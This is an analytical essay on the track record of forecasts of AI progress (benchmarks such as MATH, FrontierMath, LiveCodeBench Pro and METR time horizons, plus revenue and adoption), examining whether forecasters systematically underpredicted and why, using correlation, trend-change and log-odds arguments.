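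In July 2022, after the first results, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. He slightly overestimated the MATH score, which fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41 per cent chance to a score that low or lower. He somewhat underestimated the MMLU score, which fell at the 66th percentile.

Other forecasters also missed in both directions. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median forecast of 76.3 per cent for 2023. The outcome was 69.6, so forecasters predicted 1.35 times the actual rise from Minerva's score. Steinhardt still judged Metaculus' July 2022 forecasts slightly better than his own overall, because they were a little more optimistic and his larger miss was underestimating progress on MMLU. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5 per cent, and the outcome was 86.4.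 Its forecasters predicted only 26 per cent of the rise from 67.5, even though Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that combining two existing methods should already give about 74 per cent.

The median Metaculus forecast for the best score on the MATH benchmark by the start of 2025 was 95 per cent, close to the actual 94.8. But people could revise their forecasts until the deadline, so this accuracy shows little foresight. On the site's earlier AI questions, forecasters may even have expected slightly more progress than occurred, although the evidence is weak.

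### The tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics made forecasts on 172 questions, 38 of which had an answer by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four AI questions.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
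|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These are probabilities, so they don't give a forecast error in points. For MATH, Steinhardt reports that the experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80 per cent. The experts therefore predicted 0.67 of the rise from Minerva's 50.3 per cent to the 94.8 per cent recorded on Metaculus. The tournament may have settled its question on a lower score, in which case the share would be higher.

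The superforecasters' first answers were far more cautious. In the initial round, centred on July 2022, they gave a 5 per cent chance that the MATH score would be above 55 per cent in 2024. Minerva came within five points of that figure the same summer. The superforecasters did not know about this result when they first answered, though some of the experts may have. In the second round, the superforecasters raised their forecasts substantially.

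Forecasters in the same tournament expected too little progress in AI but too much in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost 4.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected 3.50, but it actually cost 7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 0.32 million tonnes a year, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

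Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's typical member beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The groups' median forecasts were considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

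### A mostly accurate year

Forecasters did much better in a survey about 2025 by AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to review the answers of the survey's 421 participants. The table gives the participants' median forecasts for the end of 2025. RE-Bench scores are on a scale where 1 is the level of a human expert, and the other scores are in per cent. The last column gives the percentage of participants whose 80 per cent interval contained the outcome.

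| Benchmark | Status quo | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast error | Share of the change predicted | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7 | 88 | 80.9 | −7.1 | 1.77 | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35 | 62 | 82 | 20 | 0.57 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | 12.6 | 0.74 | 85.8% |
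| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24 | 40 | 40.7 | 0.7 | 0.96 | 76.5% |

Two forecasts were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. The average error on the four benchmarks scored in per cent was about 6.6 points, most of it from Cybench. The outcomes are a little uncertain. The RE-Bench score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and other models might have done better. OSWorld's organisers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so earlier and later scores are hard to compare.

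Epoch AI published no regression for these forecasts, and one would prove little because the slope depends heavily on the starting scores. For the four benchmarks measured in per cent, regressing the actual changes on the predicted changes gives a slope of about 2.0, which would suggest that the forecasters were too cautious. But OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were answering the survey, which raised the best score from 55 to 71.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and from 2 to 24 per cent on FrontierMath. If changes are measured from the scores before the announcement, the slope is about −0.4.

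The excellent FrontierMath forecast also combines two opposite errors. The median forecast made before the o3 announcement was about 30 per cent below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10 per cent above it. Epoch AI regards the second error as a slight overreaction to the news. However, the two medians came from different respondents, so they don't show how individuals revised their forecasts.

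These forecasters were more bullish about AI than most people. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. But this half predicted the benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected such machines later.

They did worse on two quantities outside the laboratory.

| Quantity | Status quo | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast error | Share of the change predicted |
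|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, in billions of dollars a year | 4.7 | 16 | 30.4 | 14.4 | 0.44 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem, in per cent | 0.45 | 2 | 0.625 | −1.375 | 8.9 |

The revenue figures are annualised, meaning recent revenue is converted into a yearly rate. The survey's starting figure of 4.7 billion dollars used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of that year at about 6.4 billion. Using the later figure lowers the share slightly, to 0.40. Only 57.7 per cent of participants' intervals contained the outcome, the worst result in the survey. For public concern, the share of 8.9 is large because the actual change was tiny. The forecast was about 1.4 percentage points too high.

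The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecast was a 60 per cent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings.

### The expert panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel that makes new forecasts every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

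The panel made one of its largest known errors on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. In a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. That was almost five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

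Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a higher figure of 53 per cent by the end of 2025. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, had joined the panel that August. Both figures could be right, because the organisers of LiveCodeBench Pro keep changing its problems. The Institute's 33 per cent is for the problem set from the third quarter of 2025, which it treated as a minimum for settling the question. The 53 per cent may be for another set or a later model.

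As a reader noted in a comment under the Institute's post, these scores are coarse because the set had only 15 hard problems, each worth almost 7 points. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33 per cent, while the best models when the question was asked had each solved one, or about 7 per cent. A score of 53 per cent would mean solving eight. Starting from 7 per cent, the median expert predicted 0.27 of the rise to 33 per cent, or 0.16 of the rise to 53 per cent. Todd's forecast of 23 per cent was also too low for either outcome.

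According to the comment, the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 may have been a smaller advance than its score suggests. But a model that solved only those three problems would have scored 20 per cent, so the forecast of 14 per cent would still have been too low.

The panel expected slow progress on FrontierMath, a test whose results other forecasters had just predicted well. The median expert predicted a best score of 75 per cent by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50 per cent. Only 23 per cent of experts had a median forecast of at least 90 per cent. Todd reports that the best score was 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

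Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, yet in August 2025 he predicted a score of only 32 per cent for the end of 2026. The participants in AI Digest's survey had predicted a higher score than that for the end of 2025. OpenAI reported a score of about 24 per cent for o3, and Epoch AI measured about 19 per cent in its own tests. Starting from these scores, Todd predicted between a tenth and a fifth of the rise that had occurred by September 2026.

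Forecasters also underestimated how soon AI systems would handle long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes four times out of five. The median forecasts had this horizon rising from about 1.5 hours to about 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. Todd says it passed 3 hours in April 2026, while other accounts say May. The dates may differ because some accounts use a model's release date and others use the date METR published its measurement, since METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May.

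Either date is more than half a year ahead of the median forecast, but the forecast error for the end of 2026 isn't known yet. Todd predicted 6 hours and thinks this is on track. If he is right, someone who forecast 3 hours will have predicted a third of the rise in hours, or half of the rise on a logarithmic scale (one doubling out of two).

*Hurtling through 2026*, a post from the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes a similar experience with forecasts from mid-January. By early March, the forecast for METR's 50 per cent time horizon on software tasks already seemed clearly too low. A prediction that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal looked wrong by the summer, but the evidence was ambiguous on closer inspection.

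### How much work uses AI?

Forecasts of adoption depend heavily on the starting figure, which researchers later revised. The panel's survey stated that generative AI assisted 2 per cent of American work hours. A later version of the underlying study gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 per cent, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1 per cent, for November 2024.

According to Todd, who refers to work tasks rather than hours, most forecasters expected about 4 per cent by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7. They believed that the share was 2 per cent and would double, and from that baseline they predicted 0.54 of the rise. Measured from the revised baseline of 4.1 per cent, their forecast becomes a slight fall, which they did not intend. If they had seen the revised figure and still expected a doubling, they would have predicted about 8 per cent, which would have been too high.

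The panel's longer forecasts cannot be checked yet. The median expert expects generative AI to assist 18 per cent of work hours by 2030, and the median member of the public expects 10 per cent. Todd's forecast of 12 per cent by 2027 could still be right.

### Revenue and *AI 2027*

Revenue has continued to beat most forecasts. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached 100 billion by July. These companies and xAI were earning 30.4 billion at the end of 2025. From that baseline, the rise that superforecasters predicted by the end of 2026 was 86% of the actual rise by July, and this share will fall if revenue keeps growing.

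Todd's own revenue forecast may prove too high. His median was $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, though his interval includes lower figures.

Even *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, underpredicted revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would earn 38 billion dollars a year in September 2026. Anthropic's actual rate was about 65 billion, or about 27 billion more.

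On most other matters, progress has been slower than the scenario predicted. Members of the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario in 2025, and the project's grading found that progress had moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development that the scenario placed a year after publication would take about 13 to 17 months. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. It was meant to show the single most likely course of events, which can be faster than the median forecast.

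The grade depends on many judgments about vague descriptions. For instance, in one passage of *AI 2027*, companies "frequently" update their models. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's grading gave this prediction a B or B-minus because the scenario never specified how often. The same reader thought companies were releasing their best coding systems much sooner than in the scenario, where companies keep them private for months.

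### Company leaders

Todd thinks AI company leaders were the main group that expected too much, though only slightly too much. He suggests that someone who heard a leader predict a development within six months should have allowed six to eighteen months, which would make the leaders' predictions at most a year early. This rule is rough because Todd doesn't derive it from a complete list of their statements.

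The leaders' boldest predictions aren't due yet. Murphy and colleagues report that prominent leaders expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The panel's average expert gave a 23 per cent chance that by 2030 the world would look most like the rapid scenario, the one closest to some of these claims.

Many public statements are too vague to score. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one by Anthony Aguirre, who said that humanity had a year or two left to decide whether to replace itself with machines. The journalist Kevin Roose made a prediction that is easier to check, that at least one company would claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, to have built artificial general intelligence. But a company can make this claim whatever its systems can do, so the prediction is more about announcements than progress.

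### Unsolved problems in mathematics

AI researchers' largest error may be about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems of which mathematicians had solved only one. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the problem of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. If the proof holds, the survey's median forecast was 28 years too late. Todd warns that mathematicians haven't formally validated the result and that doing so could take several years. He had given a 7 per cent chance of such a solution by December 2027.

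The expert panel came closer. Its median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance below 30 per cent and another quarter above 81 per cent. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting the rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

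### Todd's overall score

Todd also graded his own forecasts. In March 2025, he described what AI systems would be like by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. He judges about three of these informal predictions to be on track and three or four to be too slow. Of the forecasts he later made for the panel and scored, three were within his intervals and two were misses, both much too low.

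He published these scores in October 2026, when several of the forecasts still had more than two months to run. Questions where progress was fast settle first, as with the language models' forecasts of scientific advances, so early scoring makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they will once all the questions close. The FrontierMath result can't be reversed, though, because a best score doesn't go back down.

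### Jobs, growth and older predictions

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. In March 2025, he too wrote that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. These forecasts gave no figures, so we can't calculate their error. They were also easy to get right, since most new technologies take longer than 18 months to change a national economy.

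Some older predictions about AI were much too high. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Five years later, hospitals still depended on radiologists and were still training them. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none in service at the end of 2020.

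The predictions about radiologists and robotaxis depended on more than test scores. A radiologist does much besides reading scans, and a robotaxi needs to drive safely almost all the time. These predictions are also famous because they failed, so they don't show how often people overpredicted AI progress in that period.

### The record by group

There seems to be no published regression of outcomes on forecasts for any of these groups, so the table gives only the direction of the errors and, where the data allow, the share of the actual change that forecasters predicted. A dash means that no forecast can be compared with an outcome.

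| Group | Benchmarks | Revenue | Adoption | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contest | Mostly too low; 0.13 for MATH in 2022 | — | — | — |
| AI experts in the tournament and panel | Too low; about 0.67 for MATH, 0.16 to 0.27 for LiveCodeBench Pro | — | Too low for 2025, but from a mistaken starting figure | Right so far in expecting little effect |
| Superforecasters | Too low, usually by more than experts | Too low; at most 0.86 for 2026 | Too low for 2025, but from a mistaken starting figure | Right so far in expecting little effect |
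| General public | Too low for FrontierMath | — | Too low for 2025, but from a mistaken starting figure | — |
| AI Digest survey | Two close, two too low, one too high; 0.57 to 1.77 | Too low; 0.44 for 2025 | — | — |
| *AI 2027* | Somewhat too fast overall | Too low for September 2026 | — | — |
| AI company leaders | Slightly too early overall | — | — | Boldest claims not yet due |

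## Do the shortfalls show that AI forecasters were biased?

Many of these forecasts were biased in the statistical sense, because they were too low on average. Critics and defenders disagree about whether the forecasters should have known better. Critics say the forecasts kept coming in too low even after earlier ones had failed publicly. Defenders reply that AI progress sped up unexpectedly, that one surprise affected many questions at once, and that people mostly hear about the forecasts that missed.

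Rational shrinkage alone is a weak defense of the forecasters, because shrinking toward a correct prior leaves forecasts right on average. To excuse a shortfall that lasts for years, defenders have to argue that the forecasters were unlucky, that the trend changed, or that a low prior was reasonable. There are too few comparable forecasts to estimate a slope reliably, so slopes can't settle the dispute. Most AI forecasts are medians, and outcomes should exceed good median forecasts only about half the time.

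### One surprise or twenty?

A single breakthrough can raise the scores on many benchmarks in the same year, so 20 low forecasts may be much weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose there are n forecasts, each error has a standard deviation of s, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρ × s². Dividing by n² gives

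Var(average error) = s² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] / n.

With independent errors, the variance would be s² / n. The correlated forecasts therefore tell us as much about the average error as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

For 20 questions with a correlation of 0.6, this is 20 / 12.4, or about 1.6.

Suppose the 20 forecasts are too low by 10 points on average and s is 15 points. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the average would be 3.4 points, and a shortfall of 10 would be strong evidence of bias. With a correlation of 0.6, the standard error is about 12 points, so an unbiased forecaster's average would be at least 10 points too low about one time in five. Correlation also weakens the evidence from counting how many forecasts were too low. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that at least 18 of 20 unbiased forecasts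 are too low is about 1 in 5,000 when the errors are independent, but almost 1 in 5 when their correlation is 0.6.

Adding questions about the same year hardly helps, because the effective number of independent questions can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.67 in this example. Collecting forecasts from several years helps more. Five questions in each of four years would be worth about 5.9 independent questions if the surprises in different years were unrelated. The correlation of 0.6 is only an illustration. With a correlation of 0.2, the original 20 questions would be worth about 4.2 independent ones.

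Bad luck could reasonably explain one poor year. In Steinhardt's first contest, two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent intervals. If the intervals were sound and the errors independent, two or more misses would happen about 5 per cent of the time. Bad luck is a less convincing explanation when large shortfalls recur in 2022, 2023 and 2026.

The measurements of progress may also share errors. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 71 quantitative records, mostly benchmark results, and found that 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. The squares of each source's share of the records add up to 0.542, so the evidence is as concentrated as if it came from 1/0.542, or about 1.85, equally large sources. If METR's tasks happened to suit recent models unusually well, all 52 records would exaggerate progress. Costa did not examine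 every record, so METR's share may be different in the full literature.

### Did the trend change?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looked for a change in the speed of AI progress. Because models soon reach the top score on individual benchmarks, the paper combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. The best models improved by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast.

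A forecaster who kept to the old trend after April 2024 would have predicted 51% of the growth that followed. A forecast halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one would have predicted 76%. Todd says many of his early forecasts were about halfway because in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would continue. He also thinks he gave too little weight to the chance of further acceleration.

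It was hard to be sure of the change at the time. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and found that it usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations with no change. An alarm is therefore at most 1/0.38, or 2.6, times as likely after a real change as without one. It would raise a forecaster's probability of a change from 10 per cent to at most 23 per cent. The actual acceleration was also slightly below Ho and colleagues' threshold of 2.

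More data should have made the change clearer. Suppose yearly progress varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 0.2 units. The log odds in favour of the faster trend would then rise by about 1.4 a year, by the learning formula for a changed trend. Over the 20 months from April 2024 to December 2025, a forecaster who initially gave a change a 10 per cent chance would typically move to about 54 per cent, and one who started at 50 per cent would move to about 91 per cent. The standard deviation is assumed, but the example shows that a sceptical forecaster could reasonably have stayed near the halfway point throughout 2025.

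The speed-up can't explain the misses of 2022 and 2023, because it came later. Ho and colleagues found that a line fitted to capabilities up to September 2024 would have underestimated the next year's progress only slightly, so a forecaster who extrapolated the trend would not have fallen far short.

### Did later forecasts improve?

If forecasters were learning that the trend was faster than they had thought, their errors should shrink over time. The record seems to fit this through AI Digest's survey. The forecasts from 2021 were mostly too low, those from July 2022 were mixed, and those in the survey were close on several benchmarks.

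But the expert panel's forecasts from the second half of 2025 were again much too low on LiveCodeBench Pro, and its FrontierMath forecasts also look too low. Learning doesn't explain why forecasters would do worse after another year of evidence.

One possible reason is that different people made the forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes AI Digest's survey as tracking something close to an "AI 2027 worldview", in which AI systems speed up AI research. People with that outlook would have expected faster progress from the start, so their accuracy doesn't show that forecasters in general had learned. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected the mistakes behind his low forecasts and that his later forecasts were more accurate. This fits the view that forecasters learned, but he was judging his own forecasts, and many of the later ones haven't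 resolved yet.

To test learning properly, researchers would need to follow the same people over several rounds of comparable questions. The expert panel could eventually provide this evidence.

### The case for a slowdown

Another defence is that forecasters had reason to expect progress to slow. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani made the case for a slowdown in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* METR had fitted an exponential curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the same models and found that growth had already begun to slow. The curve's inflection point, where it stops getting steeper, was 6 June 2025.

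The S-shaped curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. The S-shaped curve had an advantage in this comparison because it has one more parameter and Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise squared error, whereas METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues also measured the fit on the same data they had used to draw the curve, which is weak evidence of how well it predicts the horizons of new models. They accept that data alone can't rule out either curve and that continued exponential growth is plausible.

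They also proposed a model to explain the slowdown, in which a system's capability is the product of its basic ability and its ability to reason step by step. Each ability improves quickly at first and then levels off. When several technologies do this in turn, their product can look exponential until the last one begins to level off. On this view, anyone who extends the exponential curve is assuming that new breakthroughs will keep arriving.

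METR's later measurements did not fit the simple S-shaped curve. Such a curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a 50 per cent time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling could not be much above 4.5 hours. By spring 2026, the best model's 80 per cent horizon had passed 3 hours, and the 50 per cent horizon is always longer.

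Despite this failure, a forecaster in early 2026 could reasonably have given a slowdown some weight, which would have lowered the forecast. But to put the median on the slow path, the forecaster would have needed to think a slowdown more likely than not.

### Percentage points and log odds

Todd also blames his low forecasts on misunderstanding the scale. He had not fully appreciated that, if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large as one from 10 to 20 per cent. Someone who sees a score rise by two points may expect another two, when the same progress could add ten once the score reaches 10 per cent.

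Doubling can't continue all the way to 100 per cent, so Ho and colleagues used an S-shaped curve instead. Let C be a model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply scores rise with capability. Then

log odds of the score = α × (C − D).

Steady growth in capability therefore produces steady growth in the log odds, but not in the score. The table shows a benchmark on which the log odds rise by 2 each year, and a forecaster who adds the last year's gain to the latest score.

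| Year | Log odds | Score | Forecast | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | — | — |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | — | — |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 22% | 28 |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 88% | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 100% (the maximum) | −2 |

The forecaster makes a very large error in year 2 and almost none afterwards, without having learned anything. Errors can therefore shrink because a benchmark is approaching its ceiling, which can be below 100 per cent if some of the questions or answers contain mistakes. This makes the accurate late forecasts for MATH weaker evidence that forecasters improved.

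The early, flat part of the curve is especially hard to forecast because when no model does well on a new benchmark, there is little evidence of how difficult it is. Ho and colleagues think that even their statistical method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A forecaster who relied on those estimates would predict scores that were too low, even without any psychological bias.

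We can check how much of the shortfall comes from the scale by measuring the forecasts in log odds. Under the formula above, forecasters who predicted a given share of the rise in log odds also predicted the same share of the growth in capability.

| Forecast | Share in percentage points | Share in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MATH, June 2022 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Hypermind, MMLU, June 2023 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
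| AI Digest, SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 1.77 | 2.07 |
| AI Digest, FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| AI Digest, OSWorld, end of 2025 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| AI Digest, Cybench, end of 2025 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Expert panel, LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 (outcome of 33%) | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Todd, FrontierMath, end of 2026 (starting from 24%) | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Measuring the errors in log odds instead of raw scores makes the MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts look noticeably better, but they are still far too low. The change can't turn an underprediction into an overprediction, because a higher score also has higher log odds. The number of forecasts that were too low is therefore the same on both scales, although the average error and the slope may change a lot.

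We can also use the log odds to test whether the change of trend excuses the shortfalls. Together, the four AI Digest forecasts predicted 0.81 of the total rise in log odds. This is close to the 0.76 we would expect from someone halfway between the trends, so their shortfall is easy to excuse. The panel predicted a share of 0.42 and Todd 0.10, both below the 0.51 expected from someone who missed the speed-up entirely. Neither figure is precise, because a single benchmark can improve much faster than AI in general and LiveCodeBench Pro had only 15 hard problems, but the change of trend can't explain the whole shortfall in either case.

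Costa shows how strongly a slope can depend on the units. When he regressed six systems' MMLU-Pro scores on their scores on MMLU, its easier predecessor, the slope was 0.98 in log odds, 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 in logarithms. Regressing outcomes on forecasts has the same problem, so a slope of 1.3 might show that forecasters were timid, or only that the analyst chose an unsuitable scale.

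Researchers also change the benchmarks. Costa compared the old and new versions of METR's time horizons for seven systems and found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale. On average, a system with twice another's horizon on the old version had about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. A forecaster who correctly predicted a doubling on the old version would therefore seem to have predicted too little if the outcome were measured on the new one. The slope is a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.02 to 1.39.

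### Could public data have closed the gap?

The strongest evidence of inefficiency is an error that forecasters could have avoided with information they already had. The clearest example is MMLU. Steinhardt had already publicly calculated that combining two existing methods would give a higher score than Hypermind's forecasters predicted for June 2023. To justify their forecast, they would have had to believe that nobody would successfully combine the methods in almost a year, or that his calculation was wrong.

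FrontierMath is a similar case. Todd had more information than the participants in AI Digest's survey, yet he predicted a lower score than they did, for a date a year later than theirs. The participants needed no inside knowledge to make their better forecast.

We can also compare the forecasts with a simple extrapolation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that more recent data suggested a faster pace. The median forecasts started from an 80 per cent horizon of about 1.5 hours. The table applies steady doubling to that figure, assuming that the 80 per cent horizon grows at the same rate as the 50 per cent one.

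| Time left until the end of 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3.7 hours | 7.1 hours |
| 12 months | 4.9 hours | 12 hours |

The median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours were lower than even the old, slower trend implied, so even forecasters who had not noticed any speed-up should have predicted more. The best defence is that they expected a slowdown, but for the median to be this low, most of them must have thought one likely.

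Extrapolation deserves this weight because similar methods have worked reasonably well elsewhere, such as in predicting the number of transistors on a chip. But it assumes that past trends will continue smoothly, so it can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. It would also be unfair to judge forecasters against whichever trend line turned out to work best. The METR comparison partly avoids this problem, because both trends were public and the forecasts were below both.

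Differences between groups are harder to interpret. In the 2022 tournament, experts may have done better than superforecasters on AI simply because they knew more about recent research. But most of that research was public, and the superforecasters' large revisions in the second round suggest they had missed some of it at first.

The superforecasters weren't generally poor forecasters. *Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk* reports that both they and the experts were substantially more accurate than educated members of the public. They were also too optimistic about climate technology, which suggests that they don't always keep their forecasts too close to the status quo. If they were biased about AI, the cause was probably specific to AI.

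The forecasters also disagreed widely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the superforecasters on its panel predicted a score of at least 60 per cent on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030, while the median expert predicted 33 per cent. Some people with access to the same public data were therefore much more optimistic, although they may not be more accurate on other questions.

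### Anchoring on what AI can do now

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025), a former researcher at Epoch AI, offers an explanation specific to AI. Erdil argues that people judge future systems by present ones. This works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For tasks that it can't yet do, there is no trend to extend, so people tend to assume that AI will keep failing at them.

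His examples include a 2013 study of which jobs computers might take over. It was based on the assumption that computers could do only what programmers could specify in advance, which deep learning soon disproved. Later, economists described AI mainly as a tool for making predictions, shortly before systems that write text and computer code became common. A 2016 table of what AI could and could not do omitted question answering, programming and mathematics.

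Erdil makes the same criticism of an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu of how much AI will add to economic output in ten years. The estimate starts from the share of work that language models could help with, about 20 per cent, and assumes that automation would be worthwhile for 23 per cent of it. That leaves 4.6 per cent of work. Labour costs on these tasks fall by 30 per cent, and labour is half of the total cost, so the total cost falls by 15 per cent. This raises productivity on the tasks by 1/0.85 − 1, or about 18 per cent, and

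0.046 × 0.176 = 0.008,

or about 0.8 per cent of output. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that is only a better version of today's language models. But if AI learns to do new kinds of work, the figure of 20 per cent will be too low, and the estimate will rise in proportion.

Erdil argues, in effect, that forecasters use the wrong prior. Like forecaster B in the towns example, they may weigh the evidence sensibly but start too close to zero change. The examples are persuasive about the danger, but Erdil chose them after seeing how they turned out, so they don't show how often people who ignored present abilities predicted too much change.

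His alternative is also uncertain. He infers from the human brain that computers are already powerful enough for most tasks and lack only a better learning algorithm. He assumes that finding one could take any amount of computation between what researchers have already used, around 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and an upper limit of 10⁴⁵, a range of 15 to 19 factors of ten. He expects researchers to cover three of these by 2030, which gives them about a 20 per cent chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to about 10 per cent to allow for mistakes in the model. The result depends heavily on the assumption that every factor of ten is equally likely. His argument shows that a higher prior was defensible in 2025, but not that a lower one was irrational.

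The argument also applies to some misses better than others. AI systems already had some success on MATH, LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath when people made their forecasts. By Erdil's account, extrapolation should have been fairly reliable for these benchmarks, so forecasters had less excuse.

### Which forecasts do people count?

The record might exaggerate the shortfall because of how people choose questions. Researchers design new benchmarks to be hard for current models, so scores start low and have room to rise. Questions about these benchmarks often cover the years when scores climb fastest. A forecaster with no bias across all possible questions could therefore still predict too little progress on the ones people ask.

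Forecasts can also look biased because those that are too low can be proved wrong before their target date. Suppose the median forecasts for the best scores on 100 benchmarks in 2030 are well calibrated, so 50 scores will end up above their forecasts. By 2026, 15 scores have already passed their forecasts. Anyone who counts only the settled forecasts will find 15 that were too low and none that were too high, because a score that is still below its forecast in 2026 can rise by 2030.

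Whether the shortfalls show bias depends on what the forecaster expected to happen by 2026. If they gave each benchmark a 15 per cent chance of passing the 2030 forecast that early, 15 early failures is the number they expected. If they gave each only a 2 per cent chance, the failures are evidence that they underestimated progress, although correlated errors would weaken that evidence. Most published results of the expert panel don't include these early probabilities. The panel's misses on LiveCodeBench Pro are still informative because the panel also made a forecast for 2026, which GPT-5.2 passed before the year began.

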